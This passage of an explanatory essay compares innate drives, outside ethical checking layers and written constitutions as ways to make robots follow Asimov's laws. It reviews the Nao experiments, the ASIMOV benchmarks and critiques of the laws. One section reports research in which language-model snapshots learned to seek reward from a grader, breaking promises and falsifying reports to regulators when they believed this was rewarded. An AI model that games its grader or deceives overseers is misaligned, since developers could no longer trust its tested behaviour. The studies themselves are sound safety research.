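A short horizon gives a robot with drives little reason to pursue an elaborate scheme. With a discount factor of 0.9 per step, a reward 50 steps away counts for about half a percent of its value. But the same discounting made looking away more rewarding than helping.

### Evidence from language models

Researchers have measured something close to this in language models. During reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores a model's answers, and the score is the reward. The model may learn to do what its developers intended, or it may learn to work out what the grader rewards and do that. As long as the grader rewards the intended behavior, nobody can tell from the model's behavior which of the two it has learned.

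Højmark and colleagues, most of them at the AI safety organization Apollo Research and OpenAI, found a way to separate the two. They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behavior depends on its beliefs about the grader. Their test changes those beliefs:

1. Write thousands of fictional documents, such as memos and news articles, set in a world where the grader prefers one thing and users or OpenAI's leadership prefer the opposite.
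2. Train one copy of the model on these documents, and another copy on documents with the preferences swapped.
3. Give both copies the same tasks and compare how often each does the thing in question.

If the model follows the grader, the two copies behave differently in the direction of the grader's preference. The researchers didn't state the preference in the prompt because a model may disbelieve it or recognize a test. They also needed the second party because a model that learns only what the grader likes might assume that users like it too, and do it for the users' sake.

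The researchers began with choices that make no difference to anyone, such as single or double quotation marks in computer code. They tested four snapshots from the training of OpenAI's o3, all without safety training, on 14 sets of coding tasks. On average, the later snapshots sided more strongly with the grader against every other party. Their choices changed comparatively little in conflicts that didn't involve the grader, so the models hadn't just become more responsive to authority in general.

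The next test was about honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that it needed to finish its task. The table shows how often it broke the promise:

| Snapshot | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

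In each case, the documents gave OpenAI's leadership the opposite preference. The late snapshot was therefore the more honest of the two when it believed honesty would be rewarded, but by far the less honest when it believed the reverse. A developer who tested it only under the first belief would have judged it very favorably. The same pattern appeared in a second test, in which the model could falsify reports to regulators.

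Højmark and colleagues also tried the method on models that Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, had trained to cheat for reward. In one of these, based on OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the average shift toward the grader's preference was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 in the original model. In a weaker cheater, based on Kimi K2.5, the shift rose only from 2 to 15 points.

When the researchers trained three models to please a known party, the method identified the right party in nearly every comparison, but the model trained to please users still leaned slightly toward the grader on three of four sets of tasks. The rise during o3's training was clear on some coding tasks and mixed on others, and Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the kinds of tasks they tested. Their shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, adds that reward-seeking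 may be hard to train away, because punishing bad behavior might only teach the model more about what the grader punishes.

*Physics of RL* models how training could lead an AI to reason about what earns reward. In the model, the AI can solve each task either through such reasoning or with a skill specific to that task. If the reasoning gives an advantage on average and carries over to new tasks at least as well as the specific skills do, training favors it once the tasks are varied enough. An AI that is less inclined to reason this way at the start needs more variety before it switches. The article warns against taking the model's details too seriously.

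Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more or less common, and checks it against real training runs. The framework predicts that more varied training with the same amount of computation favors strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

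Reward-seeking isn't inevitable, though. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes it as one of several motives that score well in training, and says it is far from certain that any of them will arise. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) rewarded language models for beneficial traits in realistic scenarios. The models improved on dozens of tests of good behavior, including in areas outside their training, and the gains held up when people tried to undo them. The same kind of learning can therefore spread good habits as well as bad ones. But Højmark's late snapshot also did well on honesty under one of the two beliefs, so the belief-swapping test would be worth running on these models too.

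### How far this applies to robots with drives

These results apply most to robots that know a lot before they start learning from reward. The o3 snapshots could reason about graders because they had read about them. A small developmental robot with six possible actions has no concept of its own reward, so it can't deliberately pursue it. It can still discover looking away by accident, and experiments where the designer leaves a loophole open are more relevant to that kind of failure. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* trained language models on four such games, including one with a flawed measure of success and one where a model could tamper with its reward. The models often learned to exploit the flaws without being told to.

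Robots may soon have more in common with language models. Vedder argues in *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda* that robotics is adopting the same training method, with large-scale imitation followed by reinforcement learning in simulation. A household robot trained that way could know what a drive is, what its own drives respond to and where its microphone is. The findings on reward-seeking would then apply to it fairly directly.

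Developers usually finish a language model's reinforcement learning before release, so they can inspect the result first. A developmental robot keeps learning in someone's home, where its drives keep shaping what it learns for as long as it runs, and a home is about as varied as training environments get. If the prediction about variety is right, the robot has more opportunity to become a reward-seeker than o3 did, provided it can think about rewards at all. Its drives are also much harder to replace than a model's beliefs about a grader, because they are part of its design.

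A designer could still run a simpler test by putting the robot in a room with a crying doll and a switch that mutes the robot's microphone, then counting how often it goes to each.

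## Checking actions against the laws from outside the drives

A designer who doesn't trust a robot's drives can have a second program check each action before the robot carries it out. This ethical layer earns no reward when a child stops crying, so it gains nothing by turning the camera away from a crying child. But it has to predict each action's results, and the designer has to define in advance which results are bad.

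In a talk summarized in Robohub's *Ethical robots* (2013), Alan Winfield, a robotics professor in Bristol, England, outlined a robot that would list its possible next actions, try each one in an internal model of itself and its surroundings, and block the unsafe ones. Its ordinary controller would then choose among the rest. Winfield had written two years earlier that robots cannot be ethical. He now argued that a robot able to predict danger to itself could, with a surprisingly easy extension, also predict which of its actions would minimize harm to a person nearby. These two predictions would cover the Third and First Laws. He doubted the robot would satisfy a moral philosopher, but thought the approach might help people trust it.

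In 2014 Winfield, Christian Blum and Wenguo Liu tried the idea on small wheeled robots. One, the ethical robot, had the internal model, and others without one stood in for people about to walk into a hole. The ethical robot chose among points it could drive to, and it could head off a single "person" before they reached the hole. When two were in danger at once, it sometimes switched back and forth between them until both had fallen in.

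A layer that only blocks actions can't satisfy the First Law's inaction clause. The layer must also be able to plan a rescue and make the controller carry it out.

### The Nao experiments

Vanderelst and Winfield (2016), in *An architecture for ethical robots*, designed a layer that can do both, and their experiments appear to be the fullest physical test of the Three Laws so far. The design has four modules:

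- The generation module lists options, including some that the controller wouldn't suggest. In a factory, for example, it could always include stopping a person who walks toward dangerous equipment.
- The prediction module works out where each option leads. It can look up what followed the same action before, or it can run a simulation, which takes more computation but also works in situations the robot has never met.
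- The evaluation module scores the predicted results and can forbid or enforce an action. If every option is bad, it can request more. When opening a door would hit someone, a better option might be to warn them first.
- The interpretation module explains the robot's choice to people. Vanderelst and Winfield left it out of their experiments.

The researchers used two small humanoid Nao robots in a 3 by 2.5 m arena. A red Nao stood in for the human, and a blue one had the ethical layer. Two small tables marked locations A and B, and the researchers could declare either location dangerous. When the "human" said "Go to location A" or "Go to location B", the blue robot adopted that location as its goal.

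About once a second, the layer went through these steps:

1. It compared the direction of the human's gaze with the directions of A and B, took the closer match as the human's goal, and assumed a straight path to it.
2. It listed five places the blue robot could go: A, B and three evenly spaced points on the human's path. If the human wasn't moving, it listed only A and B.
3. It predicted where both robots would end up under each option. If their paths came within 0.5 m of each other, it assumed that both would stop there, because their collision avoidance would halt them.
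4. It scored each option and decided whether to override the robot's goal.

The score for either robot is

q = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(d − 0.25)))

where d is its predicted final distance from the danger in meters. A robot that ends up 0.5 m away scores 0.92, one that ends up 0.1 m away scores 0.18, and one that reaches the danger scores 0.08. The curve is steepest at 0.25 m, where the score is 0.5. Vanderelst and Winfield chose the two constants arbitrarily and report that other values gave similar results.

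The layer adds the blue robot's own score to the human's only if the human has given no order and has a predicted score above 0.75, which means ending up more than about 0.36 m from the danger. Otherwise, it uses the human's score alone. If the scores of the best and worst options then differ by more than 0.2, the layer sends the robot to the best one. If not, it does not override the controller.

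This puts self-protection last, because the robot's own safety stops counting once there is an order or a person is in danger. Obedience has no score because the order is already the controller's goal, and the layer lets the robot pursue it unless the human's score gives a reason to intervene.

Vanderelst and Winfield ran the same code in four situations. The robot's goal at the start was always B:

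| Experiment | The human | Dangerous place | What the robot did | Priority tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stays put, gives no order | B | Went to A instead | Self-protection when nothing else is at stake |
| 2 | Stays put, orders the robot to B | B | Went to B | Obedience over self-protection |
| 3 | Walks toward A, gives no order | A | Stopped the human | Human safety over self-protection |
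| 4 | Walks toward A, orders the robot to B | A | Stopped the human, then went to B | Human safety over obedience |

In the first experiment, going to B scores 0.08 for the robot and going to A scores close to 1. The gap is far above 0.2, so the layer intervenes. In the second, the order removes the robot's score from the total. The human is equally safe whichever way the robot goes, so the options tie and the robot walks into danger. In the third, the robot could stop the human only by getting in the way, and it ended up closer to the danger than the human did. In another version of the fourth experiment, where A was safe and B was dangerous, the robot went straight to B as ordered, so it wasn't ignoring orders whenever the human moved.

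The 0.2 margin compares the best option with the worst one, not with the one the human ordered. Suppose the ordered option scores 0.98 for the human, another scores 0.99, and a third scores 0.08. The gap between best and worst is 0.91, so the layer would abandon the order for a gain of only 0.01. The thresholds used with ranked drives avoid this by treating nearly equal risks as ties.

Four overhead cameras tracked reflective beads on the robots' helmets, and the researchers told the layer which table was dangerous, so it never had to recognize a person or a hazard. The human also walked at only about 0.03 m per second, while the robot could reach 0.08, so the human moved about 3 cm between two checks. A real person walks at roughly 1.4 m per second, would have crossed almost half the arena in that time, and might also step around a robot that blocked the way. The experiments show that a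 simple formula can encode Asimov's order of priority, but only when perception and most of prediction are already taken care of.

### Two people in danger

Vanderelst and Winfield then added a second human and made both A and B dangerous, with one human walking toward each. The layer now added up the two humans' scores but was otherwise unchanged. The robot went to the slower human, who was farther from danger, although they thought a reasonable robot would first save the person closest to danger and then try to save the other. When both humans were set to the same speed, the robot still went to whichever one random variation had made slower.

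An example with invented distances shows why. Suppose the robot can stop the slow human 1 m from danger or the fast one 0.3 m from danger, and the other human gets all the way there. The totals are:

- Stop the slow human: 1.00 + 0.08 = 1.08
- Stop the fast human: 0.62 + 0.08 = 0.70

The robot gets more points for a person it can stop far from danger. The layer also scores only one move at a time, so it never evaluates a plan to stop the fast person now and the slow one afterwards.

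The researchers write that they hadn't foreseen this. The rule has only a few lines, and they had tested it in four experiments, so the result is a strong warning about longer lists of rules. This failure also differs from those of innate drives, because the robot hadn't learned anything. It did exactly what the formula required, and anyone can find the reason by working through the sums.

### Proving what a layer will do

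Vanderelst and Winfield propose to address such surprises with formal verification, a mathematical proof that software has a stated property. They give this as one reason to keep the layer separate from the rest of the robot. Engineers could also use the same layer in different robots, change its rules for different jobs, and check its records after an accident. Vanderelst and Winfield accept that animals probably have no such separate layer, and that the brain most likely uses the same machinery for ethical decisions as for others.

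Model checking is a common method of verification in which a computer goes through every state a program can reach. A much simplified layer might have five options, each either safe or dangerous for the human, and be run with or without an order, which makes 2⁵ × 2 = 64 cases. The computer can check in all 64 that the layer never picks a dangerous option when a safe one is available. A test with real robots would cover only a few.

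Louise Dennis, Michael Fisher and Winfield applied this approach to Winfield's earlier design in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015). Paul Bremner and the same three researchers extended this work in *On Proactive, Transparent, and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots* (2019). They wrote the layer's reasoning as explicit beliefs, goals and plans so that they could log each decision and formally verify the reasoning. They demonstrated the layer in experiments, and they describe it as the first robot controller with formally verified ethical reasoning.

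A proof of this kind verifies the choice the layer makes from its predictions, but not the predictions themselves. If the simulation models people as walking in straight lines, a verified robot can still make the wrong choice when someone turns a corner.

Verification also wouldn't automatically have caught the problem with two humans. A proof that the robot always picks the option with the highest total would have succeeded, because the robot did. To find the problem, someone has to state a property that the robot violates, such as "go first to the person who will reach danger sooner". Even that may be the wrong property, since a robot that chases someone it can't reach in time may lose both people. Checking every case can still turn up surprising ones, but a person has to decide which are wrong.

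Vanderelst and Winfield, who don't claim that Asimov's laws suit practical robots, suggest starting with narrow jobs, such as reminding a patient to take her medicine. If she refuses, the robot would accept her decision as long as the benefit of taking it and the harm of skipping it are both below set limits. A health worker or a database would supply the figures. This rule is much narrower than the First Law, but a robot can compute it.

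### The laws as written instructions

A robot with a language model can read the laws in English. Developers often call a list of written principles like this a constitution, and they can put it in the model's instructions or use it in training. In a training method called Constitutional AI, a model criticizes and revises its own answers using the list, and developers then train it on the results. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its model Claude mostly replaced standalone principles with explanations of the reasons behind them.

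In *SciFi-Benchmark*, Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani (2025) used science fiction to test how well such rules work. They had a language model recall key decisions by robots and AI systems from 824 works, including films, novels and some nonfiction. For each decision, the model described the situation, what the machine did, and what else it might have done. In one question, based on the film *WALL-E*, a garbage-compacting robot finds a green sprout in a boot. It can look after the sprout, ignore it, crush it but keep the boot, or take the boot apart.

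This produced 9,056 questions with 53,384 answers, but people labeled only a small part of them. Three raters judged 264 answers to 51 questions from six works, one of which was "Runaround". The main results use the 189 answers on which the raters agreed completely. The researchers then asked the model Gemini 1.5 Pro about each answer and counted how often it matched the raters. They repeated the test with an instruction that told the model to swap its ideas of good and bad:

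| Rules given to the model | Normal | Good and bad swapped |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.4% | 23.3% |
| "Do what is best for humanity" | 91.0% | 44.4% |
| Three Laws | 91.0% | 70.9% |
| Three Laws, amended once | 95.8% | 45.0% |
| 128 generated rules, amended ten times | 91.5% | 92.3% |

The decisions that the machines made in the original stories matched the raters only 21.2% of the time.

The model's judgment scored almost 12 points higher with the Three Laws than without a constitution, but Sermanet and colleagues point out that the comparison isn't quite fair. Without a constitution, they had to ask the model whether an answer was desirable, which is vaguer than asking whether it violated the rules. The wording of the laws probably wasn't what mattered, since a single sentence about humanity did just as well in the normal test.

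The amended laws came from an automatic process in which the model lists ethical problems with a rule and rewrites it. The process changed another rule, which allowed violence in self-defense, into one that forbids self-defense if it poses any risk to a human. The amended Three Laws scored highest in the normal test, but they gained only nine answers out of 189 over the original. The researchers also tried 182 constitutions, some of which would have scored well by luck.

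The swapped test is more informative for a robot that strangers can talk to. Sermanet and colleagues suggest that specific rules resist manipulation better because the model can apply them without judging good and bad. "Do not exit the fenced area" means the same to a corrupted model as to a normal one. The Three Laws fit this explanation fairly well, since they did much better than the sentence about humanity. The amended version doesn't, because its text was longer and its score dropped by 26 points. The list that held up best has about 309,000 characters. That is too long for most people to review, and reading all of it before acting would slow the robot down.

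All of these questions come from stories in the model's training data, and its versions of them sometimes contain errors. In its version of *The Terminator*, for example, the military computer Skynet attacks people to protect life on the planet rather than to protect itself. The test also measures how the model judges written answers, without requiring a robot to act.

### From hospital reports to working robots

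Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmarks are closer to ordinary life. The first version, in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, includes the science fiction questions but draws mostly on hospital injury reports and images from real robots. The models' highest rate of agreement with people's judgments was 84.3%, reached with automatically generated constitutions, which did better than constitutions written by people or no constitution.

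A general rule such as the First Law may add little, because models have probably already learned that injuring people is bad. The rule doesn't specify which actions cause injury.

The later versions test more of this knowledge. According to *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), ASIMOV-2.0 covers more of the unusual injuries that occur in real life, adds generated videos, and includes tasks with physical constraints. It also tests how well a model judges the severity of a risk and predicts the consequences of an action, which is roughly what the prediction module does in the Nao experiments.

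The newest version tests whether a model can supervise a robot. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, introduced ASIMOV-Agentic in July 2026 along with new models. In this setup, a reasoning model plans the task and a second model turns its instructions into movements. Google DeepMind's *Evals* lists four abilities that the benchmark measures:

- refusing tasks that violate the robot's operating limits
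- triggering an intervention, such as a protective stop, when hardware fails or a person comes too close
- keeping the movement model away from tasks that are impossible or too unfamiliar
- asking people for help when an instruction or scene is unclear

The reasoning model therefore works much like an ethical layer, except that it also does the planning. But the four abilities mainly cover the ban on injuring people and the exceptions to obedience. None of them involves rescuing someone from a danger the robot didn't create, so they largely leave out the inaction clause.

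*Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports that the new reasoning model stops a humanoid robot when a person is nearby and lets it continue once the area is clear. It also reports that the model is better than its predecessor and other leading models at following safety instructions and detecting people. However, Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* cautions that stopping for people is a research feature and "not a guaranteed safety-rated system".

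*Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* also proposed a separate "safety brain" for robots but didn't build one. *LEASH* (2026) describes a design along those lines, with three gates around a robot's planner. Suppose someone asks a robot to pour boiling water into a cup:

1. The task gate checks the request together with the current camera images.
2. The action gate checks each step the planner proposes, such as moving the kettle over the cup.
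3. The commit gate checks again just before a critical operation, in this case the pouring. If a child has reached for the cup in the meantime, it can refuse.

After a refusal, the planner looks at the scene again and makes a new plan. The last gate matters because a safe plan can become dangerous while the robot carries it out. But the planner and all three gates use the same written policy, so they may all miss a danger it leaves out. Developers can use a different model for each gate, which helps if one misreads the scene but doesn't fix a missing rule.

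### Outside checks and innate drives compared

The clearest advantage of an outside check is that engineers can verify it, but only for some designs. They can check every case of a short formula, and the result stays valid until someone changes the formula. They could also verify the formula for an innate drive, but the drive influences behavior only through what the robot learns, which keeps changing. A constitution falls somewhere in between, because people can read all of it but nobody can prove how a language model will apply it to a new scene.

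A layer can protect people starting on the robot's first day, because a simulation can predict a burn that the robot has never caused. But it misses anything its simulation leaves out, and it can choose only from the options it's given. The blue Nao had at most five places to go, and shouting a warning wasn't an option. A robot with an aversion to cries can learn about dangers its designer didn't foresee, but usually only after someone has cried.

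Combining the drives with a checking layer can be less useful if both rely on the same sensor. In the Nao experiments, the robot could not control the overhead cameras. In a home, the layer would probably use the robot's own camera, so if the robot had learned to look away from a crying child, the layer would get no images of the child either.

Drives that work through reflexes are faster than outside checks. Electronic skin can make an arm recoil without waiting for a central controller, whereas the Nao layer had to simulate every option before acting. Language models are more capable but still have trouble with timing. Hansen and Xu tested how well Gemini Robotics ER 2 finds the exact moment of an event in a video, and it was off by an average of 0.96 seconds, long enough for a person to walk more than a meter. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* therefore leaves collision avoidance to simpler, lower-level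 systems, which the model can trigger when needed.

Without the checking layer, the robot does whatever its controller chooses, so the Nao in the first experiment would have gone to the dangerous table. A designer can make the robot stop whenever the layer fails, but stopping can also be dangerous, as with a kill switch. By contrast, a robot that has learned to move slowly near children will probably keep doing so for a while even if its cry detector breaks.

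A wrong check takes effect immediately in every robot that uses it, as the experiment with two humans suggests, but it is also easy to correct in all of them. A wrong drive is harder to reverse because the robot may already have built years of habits on it. Someone with bad intentions could change a check just as easily. Replacing the human's score q with 1 − q, for example, would make the Nao's layer select actions that leave people in danger.

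An outside check can also interfere with development. If the check prevents every spill, the robot never learns that hot oil hurts people, and its controller will keep proposing the same dangerous movements. The designer could subtract points each time the check intervenes, but the robot could then avoid the penalty equally well by avoiding danger or by finding dangerous actions that the check doesn't detect. Language models that learned to get high scores from an automated grader had a similar incentive.

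*Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends combining several safeguards. Training influences what the robot tends to do, predictive checks screen its actions, and an independent monitor can limit or stop the commands that reach the motors. The monitor runs simple checks, such as physical limits, distance from people and timeouts. The robot also has a separate emergency stop. Google DeepMind compares its own safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes in different places.

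The layer's benefit depends on how independent its failures are from those of the drives. Suppose the drives fail to prevent 1 in 100 dangerous actions and the layer also misses 1 in 100. If the failures are unrelated, both safeguards will fail in 1 case in 10,000. If half of each safeguard's failures come from the same dirty camera lens, both will fail in at least 1 case in 200. Once a robot has both safeguards, adding a second camera in the ceiling may therefore improve safety more than adding another rule.

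## Criticisms of robot ethics built on the laws

Many critics object to the Three Laws themselves, and their objections would stand even if drives or outside checks made a robot follow all three perfectly. Bartneck (2021), in *The Laws Of Robotics*, says that journalists and policymakers who ask about machine ethics often add that Asimov has already solved the problem. Winfield (2010), in *Can robots be Three Laws safe?*, wrote that he had always insisted the laws have no value whatsoever, though six years later he and Vanderelst built a robot that follows them.

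Most of the critics have written rules in mind. Innate drives escape some of their objections, but others apply to drives with more force.

### What the words mean

A law can guide a robot only if the robot can tell which situations the law covers. Clarke (1993), in *Asimov's Laws of Robotics*, treated Asimov's stories as a thought experiment about controlling machines with rules, and found many that depend on the meaning of a single word. In one, someone orders a robot to pull a bar "firmly". The robot is much stronger than a person, so it bends the bar and ruins the controls of an important experiment. In another, a mind-reading robot counts hurt feelings as harm, so it tells people whatever they want to hear.

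A manufacturer could define "human" by height, skin color or accent, and the robot would then have no duties to anyone outside the definition. The robot also has to distinguish an order from a casual request.

Salge and Polani objected in 2017 that robots can't understand words like "harm". Language models have weakened this objection, since a robot equipped with one can apply the laws sensibly in ordinary cases. The robot still can't settle cases on which competent speakers disagree, such as whether a tattoo is harm, because there is no agreed boundary for it to learn. *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics* points out that people have spent decades interpreting even the short amendments to the US Constitution.

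Vague rules can still be useful. People disagree about what counts as reckless driving, but they agree that driving blindfolded is reckless. Giving robots narrow jobs, as Vanderelst and Winfield recommend, would also help, because good driving is easier to specify than good behavior in general.

The designer of an innate drive has to answer the same questions when choosing a detector, even though the drive contains no words. If the detector often fails to recognize people in wheelchairs, the robot's First Law doesn't fully protect them. They could appeal to the text of a written law, but a drive's definition of "human" is implicit in the detector, so they may not learn that it misses them until the robot runs into them.

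### Harm to one person against harm to another

The First Law forbids a robot to harm "a human being" or let one come to harm. If two people are in danger and the robot can save only one, it breaks the law whatever it does, and the law doesn't rank the two violations. In a worse case described by Clarke, one person attacks another, and the robot might restrain the victim because the victim may have to hurt the attacker in self-defense.

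The law also has no scale for comparing risks. Suppose one action gives Anna a 90% chance of a bruise and another gives Ben a 1% chance of dying. If a bruise counts as 1 point of harm and a death as 1,000, the expected harm is 0.9 points for Anna and 10 for Ben, so the robot should choose the first action. But the law doesn't define these point values. Asimov's later robots count lives because judging people's worth would take too long, and they choose unpredictably when the harms are equal.

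A drive can't leave the question open in this way, because it turns every situation into a number, and that number may be a poor guide. A robot with an aversion to crying would go to the louder of two injured children, even if the quieter one was losing consciousness. The layer in the Nao experiments also always produced an answer, and when two people were in danger, it sent the robot to the wrong one.

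Conflicting orders cause similar trouble. If one person tells the robot to keep a window open and another tells it to keep the window closed, the Second Law requires it to obey both. If obedience is a drive based on the number of unfulfilled orders, one order is unfulfilled whether the window is open or closed. The robot has no reason to move it, so the window stays where the last person put it.

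Robin Murphy, a roboticist, and David Woods, who studies how people work with complex machines, proposed in 2009 that a robot should respond to people according to their roles. It might ignore a hacker, or politely ask someone who exceeds their authority to have a superior confirm the order. This would settle many disputes in a hospital or a factory, where people have ranks. It wouldn't help when a married couple disagree about a window, because neither spouse outranks the other.

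### Ranking the laws case by case

The laws can also conflict. A fixed order settles which law takes priority, but it gives bad results in some cases, as when a robot refuses a useful job because of a tiny risk. The philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson and the computer scientist Michael Anderson rejected the laws partly because of such conflicts. For medical robots, they proposed four duties instead: to respect the patient's autonomy, prevent harm, promote welfare and distribute resources fairly. The ranking of these duties changes from case to case.

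Vanderelst and Winfield reply that the same method would resolve conflicts between Asimov's laws, so they don't see the four duties as a fundamental advance. This seems right but incomplete. The three laws have only six possible orders, but something has to choose the right one in each case. That choice would involve most of the ethical judgment, and the laws would be little more than a list of things to consider. Reordering the laws also doesn't help when two people are in danger and the First Law protects both.

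Susan Leigh Anderson, in *Asimov's "Three Laws of Robotics" and Machine Metaethics*, suggests that a machine could learn how to choose by generalizing from ethicists' judgments about particular cases. She considers consistency more important than completeness, which she doesn't require because the ethicists themselves disagree about some dilemmas. She advises starting with machines that only advise people, since they can leave a hard case to the person who asked. A robot that acts for itself would have to freeze or decide arbitrarily, and she finds both unsatisfactory.

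Ranking innate drives case by case means giving up fixed priorities. The robot would have to learn when obedience may outweigh a small risk, and whoever taught it would control the ranking that the laws were supposed to set in advance.

### A duty to rescue everyone

The First Law's inaction clause doesn't limit whom the robot must help. According to the philosophy blog Conscious Entities, a robot that took the clause literally would probably ignore its owner and leave for the nearest famine or war zone. Someone there would always be in more danger than anyone at home, and the First Law overrides any order to stay.

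A designer could add the missing limit in words, for example by restricting the duty to people in the same building. A drive already has such a limit if it responds only to what the robot senses. A robot with an aversion to crying would help a child in the next room but would not respond to a distant famine. People's sympathy is similarly local. This is a moral defect in some respects, but it makes a household robot far more useful. The advantage disappears if the drive responds to everything the robot knows about, including the news.

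### The Zeroth Law

Asimov broadened the duty further in the novel *Robots and Empire* (1985) by adding a Zeroth Law, which forbids a robot to harm humanity or let humanity come to harm through inaction. This law overrides the other three. He had hinted at the idea in a 1950 story in which machines that manage the world's economy look after humanity as a whole.

The law repairs a real defect. Under a strict First Law, a robot would have to protect one person even if that person were about to release a virus that would kill everyone else. But Clarke, drawing on objections that Asimov's own characters raise, finds several problems with the repair:

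- Humanity is an abstraction. A robot can see an injured person, but it can't see an injury to humanity.
- Predicting what will happen to humanity is much harder than predicting what will happen to one person.
- The law encourages paternalism. In the later novels, a telepathic robot manipulates people for the general good, and the laws would even allow it to erase the memories of anyone who found out.
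- Robots may redefine the term. Clarke reads the novels as heading toward robots that count themselves as part of humanity, and eventually count only themselves.

Prediction is an even greater problem if a robot chooses by counting expected deaths. Suppose it believes there is a one-in-a-million chance that a certain scientist will cause human extinction. With about 8 billion people alive, it expects 8,000 deaths if it leaves her alone and one if it kills her. It would kill her at any probability above one in 8 billion. No robot can estimate a probability that small accurately enough to tell it from zero, so whether it killed her would depend on errors in its estimate.

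A designer could require near certainty before the Zeroth Law applies, or reserve such decisions for governments and courts. Either would prevent most of the killing, but leaving the decisions to governments and courts also removes the reason for putting the law in a robot. The objection mostly does not apply to innate drives, because no sensor measures the welfare of humanity, so a designer has nothing to attach such a drive to. A robot that tried to forecast people's empowerment years ahead would be closer to the same danger.

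### Laws that are missing

Clarke found that the Three Laws don't fully explain how Asimov's robots behave, so he wrote down the other rules they seem to follow. His extended set of seven laws forbids a robot to act unless its actions are subject to the laws, requires it to do the job it was programmed for, and forbids it to help build a robot that isn't subject to the laws. He also had to add rules for robots that supervise other robots. The extended set lost the simplicity that made the original attractive, and he warned that a real one would be even more complicated.

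People have kept proposing additions to the laws. In early 2025, Dariusz Jemielniak proposed a fourth law in *IEEE Spectrum*, forbidding a robot or AI to deceive people by impersonating a human. The Bulgarian novelist Lyuben Dilov had given his fictional robots a similar law in 1974. Asimov's laws don't mention deception, and the First Law can even encourage it, as it does with the mind-reading robot.

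The laws don't protect animals, so a robot may run over a dog as long as nobody minds. A crude innate drive could work better here, because a built-in detector for cries of pain might also respond to a yelp. The robot would then avoid hurting dogs, although nobody had intended it to.

Clarke's example of two robots and a glass of milk is a harder case for innate drives. A person has one robot add a chemical to the milk and another serve it, and the drinker dies. Neither robot knows enough to refuse, so neither knowingly breaks the First Law. Innate drives wouldn't prevent the murder either, because a glass of milk gives no sign of distress for the robots to respond to.

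Clarke concludes from Asimov's stories that no set of rules can reliably constrain robots. The stories don't fully support this conclusion, because they are a very selective sample: Asimov needed something to go wrong in each one. They show that failures are possible, but not how common they would be. Reliability is also a high standard, and rules that fall short of it can still be useful, as traffic laws prevent many accidents even though some drivers break them.

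Clarke's point about change is more worrying for innate drives. Values shift over time, and a later generation may want to replace the ones in its robots. Clarke expected most of these values to be implicit, with effects spread across the whole system rather than confined to a replaceable part. This fits a developmental robot, which builds years of habits on its drives.

### Rules that need instincts

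Conscious Entities also reports the views of Ben Goertzel and Louie Helm, two AI researchers whom the journalist George Dvorsky interviewed about the laws. They expect robots to quickly surpass human intelligence and reach a level at which rules imposed by people become irrelevant. Helm calls rules a broken foundation for ethics. The blog replies that nobody, however intelligent, can calculate all the consequences of an action, so even a superintelligent machine would need rules as a shortcut. This is a good defense of having rules, but it doesn't show that such a machine would keep the ones people gave it.

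Goertzel's other argument, which is more interesting for developmental robots, is that the ethical rules people learn work mainly by nudging instincts they would have anyway. In a robot without those instincts, the rules would have nothing to nudge. One of the blog's readers replies that a programmer should then build the laws in as the instincts. On seeing someone in the path of a bus, the robot would feel something like horror, and its desire to save the person would compete with its fear of destruction. This reply turns Goertzel's objection to written laws into an argument for innate drives, but it doesn't guarantee that the robot would follow them. Another reader points out that people can ignore their instincts.

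The design researcher Don Norman (2001), in *How Might Humans Interact with Robots?*, is less critical of the laws and thinks engineers have already built much of them into machines. Elevators and garage doors have sensors that stop them from closing on a person, which is a small part of the First Law. Many robots detect stairs or return to a charger, as the Third Law requires. He notes that the robot dog AIBO goes to its charger even when its owner wants to play, which seems to put the Third Law above the Second.

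Norman's examples are closer to reflexes and drives than to written rules, and they work without any understanding of harm. But a household robot can hurt people in thousands of ways, whereas an elevator door can hurt them in only one, which its designer knew about.

Norman criticizes two assumptions behind the laws. Asimov's robots mostly work alone once they have an order, but Norman expected real robots to work in teams with people, so they would also need rules about communicating their intentions and progress. Asimov also assumed a central controller that ranks the laws. Norman thought robots were more likely to have many local controllers that influence one another, in which case the laws would act as weights instead of strict priorities. Innate drives suit this design well, but weights can also balance each other and leave a robot stuck, as happened to Speedy.

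### Whether the laws wrong the robot

Anderson considers how the laws affect robots, whereas the earlier objections concern their effects on people. She developed this argument further in 2008. Her main example comes from Asimov's story "The Bicentennial Man". Andrew, a household robot with a talent for carving wood, earns money, wins his freedom in court and eventually wants people to accept him as human. While he is on his way to the library, some bullies order him to take himself apart. The Second Law makes him obey and the First Law prevents him from fighting back, but a human friend arrives just in time.

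Anderson's argument has two branches, depending on whether such a robot has moral standing. A being has moral standing if its interests count for their own sake. Philosophers have proposed tests for this, including the capacity to suffer, self-consciousness, and the ability to want the thing one claims a right to. Andrew passes most or all of them. If he has moral standing, the laws are immoral because they make him a slave.

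Even if Andrew has no moral standing, Anderson objects to letting people mistreat him, drawing on Immanuel Kant. Kant thought animals had no moral standing either, but he opposed cruelty to them because people who are cruel to animals become hard toward other people. Andrew's bullies likewise go on to insult his rescuer. A law that lets people abuse a humanlike robot may therefore end up harming people, so Anderson concludes that the laws are an unsatisfactory basis for machine ethics whether or not Andrew has moral standing.

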